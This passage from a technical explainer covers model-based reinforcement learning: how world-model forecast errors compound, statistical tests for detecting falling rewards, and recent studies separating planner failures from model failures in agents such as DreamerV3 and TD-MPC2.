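| Return gap | After the episode | Yes | All errors combined | A worse policy lowers it if the forecast assumed the old one |
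| Surprise at a state | After each observation | Yes | Errors in predicted states | Something only if the policy's choices were part of the prediction |

### Writing the return gap as a sum of one-step errors

The expected return gap is the true expected return $J(\pi)$ minus the return $\hat{J}(\pi)$ that the model predicts for the same policy. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact formula for this gap. For an undiscounted task of $H$ steps, the derivation takes four steps. Let $\hat{V}_t(s)$ be the return that the model forecasts from state $s$ at step $t$, with $\hat{V}_H = 0$.

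1. Along a real episode, add up $r_t + \hat{V}_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}_t(s_t)$ over all steps. These are TD errors with the model's forecast in place of the critic, so their sum is the return obtained minus $\hat{V}_0(s_0)$.

2. By definition, $\hat{V}_t(s_t)$ is the predicted reward plus the average of $\hat{V}_{t+1}$ over the next states that the model predicts, averaged over the policy's actions.

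3. Now average the terms in step 1 over the real environment's randomness. This gives the true expected reward plus the average of $\hat{V}_{t+1}$ over the real next states. Subtracting the expression in step 2 leaves, for each state and action,

$$\Delta_t(s,a) = r(s,a)-\hat{r}(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat{P}(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,\hat{V}_{t+1}(s')$$

where $P$ and $\hat{P}$ are the real and predicted probabilities of the next state.

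4. Add these errors up along the states and actions that the policy really visits:

$$J(\pi)-\hat{J}(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathrm{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\Delta_t(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Each $\Delta_t$ consists of a reward error and a transition error, and the transition error matters only as far as it changes the forecast. If the model confuses two states from which it forecasts the same return, the confusion adds nothing to $\Delta_t$. Zhu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model puts all its probability on the wrong next states and still forecasts the correct return for every policy. An agent with such a model would be surprised at every step but would have a return gap only by chance.

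The average is taken over the real states the agent visits, so a model that is correct in those states will forecast the right return even if it is badly wrong elsewhere. A gap of zero does not prove that the model is correct there, since positive and negative errors can cancel.

An agent can't compute $\Delta_t$ from a single visit, because it sees one next state and not the probabilities $P$. It can compute only the noisy TD error from step 1. That still requires $\hat{V}$, which comes either from new rollouts at every visited state or from a critic trained in imagination, and the critic adds its own errors. The formula also covers only the actions the agent took, and Zhu and colleagues prove that such episodes alone aren't always enough to determine whether the model or the agent's way of choosing actions caused a loss.

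The formula also gives a limit on how wrong the forecast can be:

$$|J(\pi)-\hat{J}(\pi)|\le\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathrm{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[|r-\hat{r}|+\mathrm{span}(\hat{V}_{t+1})\,\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat{P})\Big]$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $\hat{P}$ assign to the same event. The span is the highest forecast value minus the lowest. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability, the forecast changes by at most 1% of the span, which happens when that 1% moves from the next state with the highest value to the one with the lowest.

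The older form of this result is the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002 on efficient exploration. It replaces the errors at visited states with the largest errors anywhere. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of $\gamma$, it states that

$$|V-\hat{V}|\le\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

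where $\epsilon_R$ is the largest reward error and $\epsilon_T/2$ is the largest total variation distance. Some authors use the name for the exact formula too. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, calls a discounted version of it the simulation lemma.

### Why small errors add up

An error in one predicted reward affects the forecast once. An error in a predicted transition puts the simulation in the wrong state, where it can spoil every later reward. In a task of $H$ steps, the first transition can spoil $H-1$ rewards, the next $H-2$, and so on, which adds up to $H(H-1)/2$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, no reward error exceeds $\epsilon_r$ and no total variation distance exceeds $\epsilon_p$, then

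$$|J(\pi)-\hat{J}(\pi)|\le H\epsilon_r+\frac{H(H-1)}{2}R\,\epsilon_p$$

The discounted lemma has the same pattern, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the transition error grows with the square of this horizon and that reward errors are less severe.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate how forecast error grows with the number of steps using a process that earns a reward at every step after the first, and a model that wrongly gives it a small chance of entering a dead end at each transition. The same growth occurs when a model is too optimistic. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 for every step after the first while it stays upright, and has a 0.1% chance per step of falling over for good. Its model never predicts a fall, so its one-step predictions are right 99.9% of the time. Over 100 steps, the model forecasts a return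 of 99 and the robot averages 94.2. Over 1,000 steps, the model forecasts 999 and the robot averages 631.

The square can't go on growing forever, because a model can't misplace more than all of its probability. Lobel and Parr show that the usual proof of the simulation lemma ignores this limit. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 and a total variation distance of 1%, the old bound allows an error of 1,108, although with rewards of at most 1 the discounted return can't exceed 333. Their corrected bound is

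$$|V-\hat{V}|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

which comes to 256 in this case if the rewards are predicted perfectly. No smaller bound would be correct, since they construct a pair of environments that differ by exactly this amount. The version for a fixed number of steps matches the falling robot's shortfall exactly.

Model errors distort forecasts less in tasks with a single reward at the end. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that the errors of the individual steps add up at most linearly in such tasks. For example, an error of 0.1% per step over 100 steps can shift the forecast chance of success by up to 10 percentage points, plus any error in judging the final state.

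Total variation is better suited to tasks with discrete states than to robotics. If a deterministic model predicts a joint angle of 30.0 degrees and the real angle is 30.1, the predicted and real outcomes don't overlap, so the total variation distance is already at its maximum of 1. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) instead measure the distance between predicted and real states. Their bound has separate terms for reward and dynamics errors, and the dynamics term depends on how strongly the environment, the reward and the policy amplify small differences between states. The bound applies only if the discounted amplification stays below a fixed limit. A collision can break that condition, because a tiny difference in a robot arm's position can determine whether it hits a ball.

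Timor and colleagues checked the bound on 525 artificial combinations of task, policy and imperfect model. It held every time, but at the median it was about 65 times larger than the actual gap. Bounds like this explain why forecasts get worse as the horizon grows, but they are far too loose to use as error bars, so an agent has to get its error bars from the returns it actually receives.

### Testing a gap against chance

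Suppose an agent forecasts a return of 8, its returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 2, and one episode ends at 7. That result is half a standard deviation below the forecast. If returns roughly follow a bell curve, about 31% of episodes would end at 7 or lower even if the agent's average return really is 8.

If the mean over 20 episodes is 7, the same shortfall means much more. The standard error of the mean is $2/\sqrt{20}\approx 0.45$, so

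$$z=\frac{7-8}{2/\sqrt{20}}\approx-2.2$$

With a correct forecast, a mean this low would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, that the policy stays the same, and that the standard deviation of 2 describes real episodes. If the agent estimates the standard deviation from its model's rollouts, and these vary less than real episodes do, ordinary bad luck will look like evidence of a bad forecast. The forecast is also uncertain. If it is the average of 100 rollouts with the same standard deviation, its standard error is 0.2, and including this error reduces the shortfall to about 2.0 standard errors. When episodes start from different situations, each one needs its own forecast, and the agent should test whether the average gap between forecast and obtained reward differs from zero.

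Small declines take many episodes to detect. The agent in this example needs about 25 episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true shortfall of 1, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A shortfall of 0.5 takes about 100 episodes, so a physical robot could perform poorly for a long time before detecting it.

Repeating the test after every episode and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate. For example, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests that reuse earlier episodes are correlated, so the increase is smaller, but the rate is still well above 5%.

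Even a genuine gap between forecast and obtained rewards does not identify its cause, since the forecast may have been too high from the start. Comparing new episodes with earlier real ones is a better way to find out whether performance has fallen.

### A sequential test for falling rewards

Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, compare a trained agent's rewards with those from reference episodes recorded while it worked properly, without using a world model or any other forecast. They assume the agent's policy no longer changes. Their aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after rewards begin to fall, even in the middle of an episode.

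Standard tests for a falling average assume independent measurements from a single distribution, but rewards within an episode are neither independent nor identically distributed. In HalfCheetah, a simulated task in which a two-dimensional cheetah must run as fast as possible, Greenberg and Mannor found that correlations between rewards lasted hundreds of time steps and that the variance changed during the episode. They therefore treat an episode of $T$ steps as one measurement with $T$ components, and estimate the components' mean and covariance from the reference episodes.

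Their basic statistic is a weighted sum of the rewards so far:

$$s=\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X$$

Here $X$ is the list of rewards, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The weights are small for noisy time steps and account for correlations between rewards. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and both fall by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, which is 0.2 of its standard deviation. The weighted sum gives the noisy reward a hundredth of the other's weight and falls by about one standard deviation, so the decline is about five times larger relative to the noise.

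If rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and fall by the same amount at every step, the test detects the fall at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. Without the assumption of normality, it is still at least as powerful as the plain mean when it covers many episodes. Greenberg and Mannor also derive a variant for declines that affect only part of the episode, in which they sum only the lowest components after the covariance correction.

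To control false alarms over repeated tests, they use a bootstrap, a method that resamples recorded data:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference set and string them together. This preserves the correlations within each episode.
2. Run every planned test along this artificial sequence, and record the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat many times, and set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of the sequences would have triggered it.

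The 5% then applies to a whole run. In HalfCheetah, a run had 50 episodes with 40 test points each, so the threshold had to allow for 2,000 test points.

Greenberg and Mannor tried the method on HalfCheetah, Pendulum (keeping a pole upright) and Humanoid (walking without falling). They trained an agent for each task, recorded 3,000 to 10,000 reference episodes, and then changed the environment, for example by altering gravity or raising the penalty for forceful actions. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5% per run. The new tests detected the higher penalty in every run, usually within a few episodes. In Pendulum, a test on the plain mean failed to detect even a tripled penalty. The variance of Pendulum's rewards differs between time steps by up to five orders of magnitude, so the noisiest steps dominate the plain mean.

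But the weighted tests failed when the researchers lengthened the pole, because some heavily weighted rewards rose slightly while others fell. Running the partial-decline test alongside two standard ones solved this with only a small loss of power. When the researchers shortened the pole, the weighted tests raised an alarm even when the average reward had gone up. An alarm therefore means that the rewards no longer resemble those in the reference episodes, which usually but not always means lower competence.

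The higher penalty also affects the four measures of error differently. It changes only the reward, so an agent with a fixed policy moves exactly as before and the observed states are no more surprising than usual, but one-step reward errors would appear at once. The test works on any signal recorded in episodes, so an agent with a world model could apply it to its reward errors or TD errors. Greenberg and Mannor suggest using signals other than reward in model-based systems but leave this to future work.

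### Surprise as a trigger for a new forecast

A delivery robot that finds its route blocked shouldn't wait for its return to fall. In the method of Conlon and colleagues, Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment, the signal for a new forecast is a low Surprise Index. The index is the total probability of all outcomes that were no more likely than the one observed:

$$\mathrm{SI}(e)=\sum_{e':\,p(e')\le p(e)}p(e')$$

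The score runs from 0 (most surprising) to 1 (least surprising) and works like a p-value. The version here includes ties because the strict inequality printed in the paper would, for whole-number counts, give the worst possible score to an outcome predicted with certainty.

Suppose the model predicts the number of craters in the robot's view at a given step, with probabilities of 1% for none, 20% for one, 50% for two, 27% for three and 2% for four. If the robot sees one crater, the index is 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.23. If it sees four, the index is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. Comparing the observed outcome with the others matters because in a large state space every individual outcome is improbable, including the most ordinary ones.

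The algorithm works as follows.

1. Before setting off, the robot simulates the whole task from its starting state. It stores the predicted distribution of each monitored quantity for every time step.
2. It computes its GOA score from the simulated outcomes and reports it.
3. At each real step, it observes the state and retrieves the stored prediction for that step.
4. It computes the Surprise Index of each monitored quantity and takes the lowest.
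5. If the lowest value is under the threshold, which was 0.05 in the experiments, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current state. It replaces the stored predictions and reports a new GOA score. Otherwise it carries on with the old forecast.

The stored predictions, sometimes made many steps earlier, come from a simulation in which the policy chooses the actions. A low index can therefore mean that the environment has changed, that the model's errors have compounded, or that the robot isn't moving as its policy commanded.

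The threshold applies to each observation rather than to a whole run, so even with a perfect model, monitoring two quantities over 50 steps could trigger up to five unnecessary simulations on average. These take computing time but do little other harm, since each new forecast should resemble the old one.

Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three goals on a 50 by 50 grid. Hitting too many craters broke the robot, and dust zones made its movements erratic. The robot could detect obstacles up to ten squares away and counted the craters and dust zones in view. It had a separate policy for each goal, trained on a grid without obstacles.

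In the first experiment, the robot chose its goal at random, by the highest GOA score at the start, or with the event-triggered method, which let it switch goals after each new assessment. It attempted 100 deliveries per condition. When the obstacles stayed where the robot's map showed them, both kinds of assessment led to significantly more deliveries than random choice, with no difference between the two. When the obstacles moved at step 10 without the robot's knowledge, the event-triggered method led to significantly more deliveries than either alternative. The robot never repeated its forecast on a fixed schedule, so the experiment shows that updating the forecast is useful but not that surprise is the best trigger.

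The second experiment had a single goal. In one condition, the grid started empty, obstacles appeared at step 10, and they vanished at step 30. The other condition reversed this order. Over 100 episodes per condition, the robot's confidence differed significantly between the conditions at the start and after each change, and it was higher in the condition that was easier at the time. The experiment did not compare confidence with how often the robot succeeded, so a confidence score of 0.8 might still have been far too high.

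The robot's world model was also a copy of the simulator rather than a learned model. It had the same rules of movement and lacked only the obstacles the robot didn't yet know about. The robot's forecasts could go wrong because its map was outdated, and seeing the new obstacles was enough to correct them. But if a learned model underestimates friction, a surprising observation will trigger a new simulation with the same wrong friction. The trigger also depends on how widely the model spreads its predictions. If the spread is too narrow, ordinary observations will trigger a new simulation at almost every step. If it is too wide, even a blocked route may not trigger one.

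## What success and failure reveal about the policy and the model

An agent that earns less than it forecast may still be competent. The return gap measures how far the agent's result was from its forecast, whereas competence depends on whether its policy meets a standard. Suppose a delivery robot has to succeed in at least 60% of its attempts to count as competent. If it forecasts 90% and achieves 70%, it is competent, but its forecast was too high. A robot that forecasts 20% and achieves 20% is not competent, even though it has no return gap.

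Even when the robot falls below the standard, the cause is still unclear. Its decision rule may have chosen badly from accurate predictions, its world model may have given a sound decision rule inaccurate predictions, or both may be at fault. These problems need different remedies. Training the decision rule further on an inaccurate model can reinforce a bad decision, and collecting more data is wasteful if the model is already good enough.

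### Splitting the lost return

*Dual-Frontier*, which was under review in September 2026, formalizes this problem of failure attribution. Zhu and colleagues treat the decision rule as a fixed procedure that takes a world model and produces a policy. In an agent like TD-MPC2, the procedure is roughly the planner with its settings and computing budget. In a Dreamer agent, it would have to include training the policy network in imagination.

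They compare three returns, all measured in the real environment. $J^*$ is the best return that any policy under consideration can achieve. $J(\pi^\circ)$ is the return of the policy that the same procedure would produce if it had a perfect model. $J(\hat\pi)$ is the return of the policy that it produces from the learned model. The lost return $R$ then splits into an agent part $A$ and a model part $W$:

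$$R = J^*-J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\big[J^*-J(\pi^\circ)\big]}_{A}+\underbrace{\big[J(\pi^\circ)-J(\hat\pi)\big]}_{W}$$

Suppose the best possible return is 10, and the procedure would earn 8 with a perfect model but actually earns 5. Then $A = 2$ and $W = 3$. This calculation doesn't use the agent's forecast, so lost return and the return gap are separate quantities.

The model part can be negative, because a model error can accidentally lead a poor procedure to a good choice. It can also be large when the model is almost perfect. Zhu and colleagues describe a choice between three actions with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The procedure takes the second action if the model predicts any reward for the first, and otherwise takes the third. If the model predicts 0.001 for the first action, the agent takes the second and receives 0 instead of 1. The rule is unrealistic, but it shows that $W$ depends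 on the procedure as well as on the accuracy of the model.

### A loss that experience cannot explain

Zhu and colleagues' proof that an agent's own episodes, however many, can't always separate $A$ from $W$ uses a task with two steps. The agent's first action leads either to a good state, where the second step earns 1, or to a bad state, where it earns nothing. There are three possible first actions:

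- $a_0$ always leads to the bad state.
- $a_1$ leads to the good state with probability $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1.
- $a_2$ always leads to the good state.

The world model wrongly predicts that all three actions lead to the bad state. The planner is also flawed because it compares only $a_0$ with $a_1$, and it takes $a_0$ if they are tied. With this model they are always tied, so the agent takes $a_0$ in every episode and gets a return of 0. The best available return is 1, from $a_2$, so the lost return is always 1.

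| $\lambda$ | How often $a_1$ works | Return with a perfect model | Agent part $A$ | Model part $W$ | Return obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | Never | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a_1$ always works, the planner would have chosen it with a perfect model, so the whole loss is due to the model. If $a_1$ never works, a perfect model would have changed nothing, and the whole loss is due to the planner's failure to consider $a_2$. The agent never tries $a_1$, so its experience is the same in both cases.

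The size of the resulting error follows in a few lines. Let $x$ be any estimate of $A$ that the agent computes from its episodes. The true value is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, while $x$ has the same distribution in both. The distances from $x$ to 0 and to 1 always add up to at least 1, so

$$\max\big(\mathrm{E}|x-0|,\;\mathrm{E}|x-1|\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{E}\big[|x|+|x-1|\big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

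The worst-case expected error is therefore at least 0.5, which is no better than answering 0.5 without looking at the data. Knowing exactly how the planner and the model work doesn't reduce this error. The result also holds for planners that estimate the value of each action from a limited number of random rollouts.

In this task, the model predicts a return of 0 and the agent gets 0, so the return gap, reward errors, TD errors and surprise are all zero in every episode. The agent's forecasts are perfect, but it gets none of the reward it could have earned. Accurate forecasts along the path an agent takes can't show how much reward it is missing elsewhere.

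This worst case assumes an agent that never varies its choices. DreamerV3 samples its actions from its policy, so it might try $a_1$ now and then and learn how often that action works. This helps only with actions the policy takes reasonably often.

### Trying the untried action

An agent can resolve the ambiguity by taking $a_1$ on purpose. One attempt isn't enough unless the outcome is certain, but repeated attempts give an increasingly good estimate of $1-\lambda$, and therefore of both parts of the loss.

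Zhu and colleagues also work out how many episodes a more general test needs. Run the actual policy and the perfect-model policy for $m$ episodes each, along with a third policy known to be close to the best, and compare their average returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the estimate of $W$ is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2m}}$$

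Estimating $W$ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 960 episodes of each policy. The larger obstacle is that the test needs the policy that the procedure would produce from a perfect model. In the two-step task, the agent can work out this policy once it knows how often $a_1$ succeeds, and researchers with a simulator can often supply it. A robot in a real kitchen usually can't work it out, because it doesn't have a perfect model.

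### Verify, then promote

*Dual-Frontier* therefore replaces the question of blame with a narrower one, which is whether the evidence justifies a particular change in behaviour. The agent compares a proposed policy with a reference policy, such as the one it already uses, and calculates a margin:

$$T = S - B - \xi$$

$S$ is the world model's estimate of the proposal's advantage. $B$ bounds how far the model's errors could distort that estimate, and $\xi$ allows for the limited number of rollouts behind it. The agent adopts ("promotes") the proposal only if $T$ is positive.

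Suppose $S$ is 0.30 and $\xi$ is 0.05. With $B = 0.15$, the margin is 0.10 and the agent adopts the proposal. With $B = 0.30$, the margin is −0.05. The proposal still looks promising, but the model isn't reliable enough to support it, so the agent should test the relevant predictions in the real environment. If $S$ is smaller than $\xi$, the agent can't tell whether its model favours the proposal, so it sets the comparison aside. A rejection doesn't show that the model or the policy is bad.

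The guarantee depends on the bound $B$. One way to set $B$ is to collect earlier comparisons for which the true advantage is known, and choose a value that the model's error rarely exceeds. If new comparisons resemble these, the chance of adopting a proposal that brings no improvement stays under a chosen level, such as 5%. But this 5% is a share of all proposals, not just the adopted ones. An agent that adopts one proposal in ten could meet it even if half of its adopted changes were useless or harmful. The guarantee also fails to hold in unfamiliar situations, where new comparisons no longer resemble the earlier ones.

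Small advantages take many trials to verify. Suppose a familiar action succeeds half the time, and an untried one succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time. By the paper's lower bound, an agent needs at least 17 trials to tell which, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If the alternatives are 51% and 49%, a tenth of the difference, it needs at least 1,657 trials, about a hundred times as many.

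### How well the rule worked in experiments

Zhu and colleagues first tested their theory in small artificial worlds with 16 states, four actions and episodes of 4, 8 or 12 steps. The world model was a table of transition probabilities estimated from sampled transitions. In 400 paired tests, the agent had the same model and record of past episodes, but the worlds differed in one untried action. Without trials of that action, attribution was correct 50.25% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. With enough targeted trials, it was always correct, and the average error in the estimated effect of the model fell from 0.090 to 0.019.

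In a second test, on 11,520 proposed decisions, accepting every proposal with a positive predicted advantage led to harm in 5.10% of cases. The verify-then-promote rule reduced this to 0.30% and still improved returns overall. In a third test, agents kept learning while they acted, all with the same number of real transitions. There were 44 harmful updates without the rule, 10 with the rule and evenly spread data collection, and 4 with the rule when agents collected data where decisions were still open.

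These results confirm the mathematics under favorable conditions. The strict version of the rule requires repeated samples of every action in every state, which is feasible with 64 state-action combinations but not with camera images. When data are scarce, this version can reject every proposal. Targeted data collection also wasn't always better.

A second set of experiments applied the rule to two language-model agents that call software tools, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. For each request, the agent wrote a tool call, and a language-based world model called Qwen-AgentWorld proposed a revision and predicted its consequences. The rule then decided which version to use. Averaged over three benchmarks, Llama succeeded on 63.5% of requests by itself and 91.6% with Dual-Frontier, while Qwen3 succeeded on 74.0% by itself and 92.0% with Dual-Frontier. Both agents succeeded on only about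 51% when they accepted every revision.

However, the published figures are inconsistent. On BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark, Llama succeeded on 22.50% of requests when it accepted every revision, so only 22.50% of the revisions were correct. Dual-Frontier accepted the revision on 55.62% of requests and kept the original call on the other 44.38%. Even if every original call it kept was correct, its success rate couldn't exceed 22.50 + 44.38 = 66.88%, but the paper reports 78.12%. The figures for Qwen3-8B on this benchmark have the same problem, with a maximum of 68.26% and a reported 79.38%. According to the paper, every rule chose between the same original calls and revisions, so either that description or some of the numbers must be wrong. Until someone resolves this, the tool-use results are weak evidence for the rule.

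The researchers set $B$ using the correct answers to a fifth of the requests in each benchmark, but an agent in a new situation has no such answers. Each decision also concerned a single request, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that build up over long episodes.

### High rewards from a poor model

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested whether an agent's success proves that its world model is right. It studied three agents, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM (LeWorldModel). LeWM is a joint-embedding predictive architecture that learns to predict its latent states without reward, then plans with the trained model. The tasks were Pendulum (swinging a pole upright), CartPole (doing so by moving a cart) and Reacher (bringing the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target). For each task, the researchers trained four copies of each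 agent from exact physical states and another four from images.

A world model is called faithful if encoding the current situation and then predicting one step ahead gives the same latent state as taking that step in the real environment and then encoding the result. The latent state must also preserve all the information about the physical state.

Their main measure is latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of an episode and predicts $H$ steps ahead from the recorded actions, without new observations. For each episode $e$, the researchers compare the predicted latent state $\hat z_{e,H}$ with the state $z_{e,H}$ that the model infers from the real observations:

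$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum_e\lVert z_{e,H}-\hat z_{e,H}\rVert^2}{\sum_e\lVert z_{e,H}-\bar z_H\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar z_H$ is the average latent state over all episodes. A perfect prediction scores 100%, always predicting the average scores 0%, and anything worse scores below 0%. Because a model could score well by making all its latent states alike, the researchers also trained separate networks to decode positions and velocities from the latent states.

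Some of the results on CartPole show how loosely reward and consistency are related:

| Agent and input | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, physical state | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, physical state | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, physical state | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image plus true velocities | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward whether its 30-step predictions were good or barely better than a constant guess. LeWM failed at the swing-up task despite a consistency of 94.4%. Thirty steps last well under a second and the swing-up takes longer, so accurate predictions over that span weren't enough for LeWM's planner to succeed.

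Learning from images is hard partly because a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving. The decoders' error, as a percentage of the error of a control network trained on shuffled data, was 0 to 7% for positions and 3 to 22% for velocities. The velocity error was clearly larger for models that learned from images. Supplying the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8% but barely changed its reward. LeWM had trouble even when no information was missing. When it received the complete physical state in a scrambled but fully recoverable form, its consistency and reward both fell as the scrambling became more complex.

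A policy can succeed with a model like this in several ways. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 receive a new observation at every step, which corrects the latent state before a long prediction can go wrong. They also need only the distinctions that affect reward. In the formula for the return gap, an error that leaves the forecast value unchanged adds nothing to the gap. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training on one task encourages such shortcuts, and that the policy and value networks may contain predictive information that the dynamics model lacks. They didn't test these explanations separately.

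The test episodes used random actions to cover as many physical states as possible, including states that a trained policy would rarely visit. An outcome forecast only has to be accurate in the states the policy visits, so a low LRC in these episodes doesn't prove that the agent would forecast its own return badly. The study didn't test such forecasts. The results do show that a high reward isn't evidence that long rollouts can be trusted.

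The tasks are also very simple, with deterministic physics and three to six state variables. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present them as counterexamples rather than as a survey of all world models. A model that can't predict a single pendulum from images probably wouldn't do better in a cluttered room, but agents in harder tasks may need an accurate model.

### Planning failures with a perfect model

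In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator, which is close to the comparison that *Dual-Frontier* calls for. They tested a simulated robot arm on 16 manipulation tasks. Their planner replans as it goes, like TD-MPC2's, but simply picks the action sequence whose imagined states come closest to a target.

With a perfect simulator and rollouts of five steps, the arm succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% of the time when it was 20 steps away. The learned model achieved 40% at 20 steps. A perfect model therefore improved the result by about one percentage point, and nearly all of the remaining loss was due to the planning procedure. (The comparison isn't exact, because the simulator version measured physical distance to the target and the learned version measured distance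 between latent states.)

The planner fails because it rewards every step that brings the arm closer to the target. Many tasks require a detour, such as moving the gripper around an object before grasping it. If the rollout ends before the detour leads to higher reward, good and bad plans score about the same.

Alrasheed and colleagues also measured how far ahead the learned models could guide a choice. They tested whether the model ranked an expert's next five actions near the top when compared with 100 random sequences. With five-step rollouts, it did so only for targets up to five or ten steps away, depending on the image encoder, whereas the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the prediction network 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't extend this range. Rollouts that reached the target extended the range to at least 20 steps.

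This means that an agent that attributes its failures to its model would collect more data and train a larger network, neither of which would help. For distant goals, replanning after new observations succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 47% for a single plan that reached as far as the goal. Intermediate targets taken from an expert raised the success rate to 76%. However, the planner in this study has no critic. A good critic estimates progress beyond the end of the rollout, which is the kind of score that Alrasheed and colleagues say short rollouts need.

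### Errors that spoil choices and errors that spoil forecasts

The overall size of a model's prediction errors is also a poor guide to how much they affect the choice of action. Suppose three actions would move a robot forward by 1, 2 and 3 metres, and the goal is to move as far as possible. A model that predicts 11, 12 and 13 metres has an average squared error of 100 but ranks the actions correctly, while one that predicts 3, 2 and 1 metres has an average squared error of only about 2.7 but leads the robot to choose the worst action.

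Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split prediction errors along these lines. They restored a simulator to the same state many times and tried 300 action sequences from it. For each action $j$, let $z_j$ be the latent state that really follows and $p_j$ the predicted one, with averages $\bar z$ and $\bar p$ over all $K$ actions. Then

$$\frac1K\sum_j\lVert p_j-z_j\rVert^2=\lVert\bar p-\bar z\rVert^2+\frac1K\sum_j\big\lVert(p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\big\rVert^2$$

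The first term on the right is the error that all actions share, such as the extra 10 metres in the example. The second is the error in the differences between actions.

The researchers examined four kinds of model on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task. The shared error was the larger term in 14 of the 16 combinations. They then used the true outcomes to correct one term at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the differences led to better choices than correcting the shared error, even though it left more total error. In a separate test with LeWM, however, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. A shared error can also mislead a planner that looks for the outcome closest to a target.

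An agent can perform worse even when its world model's prediction error falls. Removing the part of LeWM's training that keeps its latent states from becoming alike cut its prediction error by a factor of about 10,000 but lowered its success rate on every task. The researchers also tried several training objectives intended to improve the predicted differences between actions. Some did, but the researchers couldn't confirm that this made the agent more successful.

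A model that is good enough for choosing actions may not be good enough for forecasting the agent's own results. If the numbers in the example were returns, an agent using the first model would select the best action, forecast a return of 13 and obtain 3. The gap of −10 would look like a serious failure, although no agent could have chosen better. The shared error does not harm this choice, but it makes the forecast much too high. Min and colleagues studied predicted states rather than returns, but the same arithmetic applies.

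### An accurate model and a forgotten skill

An agent can also keep a good model and lose the ability to use it. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks one after another. The world model kept learning from a store of all past episodes. After the fourth task, the agent still did well on three of the tasks, but its average return on SimpleCrossing had fallen to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three training runs, below the pass mark of 0.6.

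Nijjer then tested each part of the agent separately and found that only the actor had lost the skill. The reward head distinguished successful steps in SimpleCrossing from unrewarded ones as well as it had when the agent first learned the task. The continue head still detected when episodes ended, and the critic's average estimate for states from earlier tasks had risen from 0.84 to 0.91.

Nijjer froze the model and retrained the actor on imagined rollouts alone to check whether the model contained enough information to restore the actor's performance. DreamerV3's usual training method failed in all three runs, and in one the return fell to zero. A simpler method, which trained the actor to copy the best quarter of its own imagined rollouts, succeeded in all three and raised the return to between 0.85 and 0.92. Both methods used the same frozen model, so the usual method can't have failed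 because the model lacked information.

Nijjer then built this copying method into ordinary training as "dream rehearsal", in which the agent regularly practises earlier tasks in imagination while it learns a new one. With it, the agent passed all four tasks in every run, and later all eight tasks of a longer sequence. Copying successful real episodes also worked, though it preserved less of the skill on SimpleCrossing. The experiments used small grid worlds, three runs per condition and one task order per sequence, so it is unclear how common this kind of forgetting is in larger agents.

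A forgotten skill is hard for an agent to detect. The critic's values stayed high when they should have fallen with the actor's performance, so an outcome forecast taken from the critic would have given no warning. The agent would have discovered the problem only by returning to the old task and failing.

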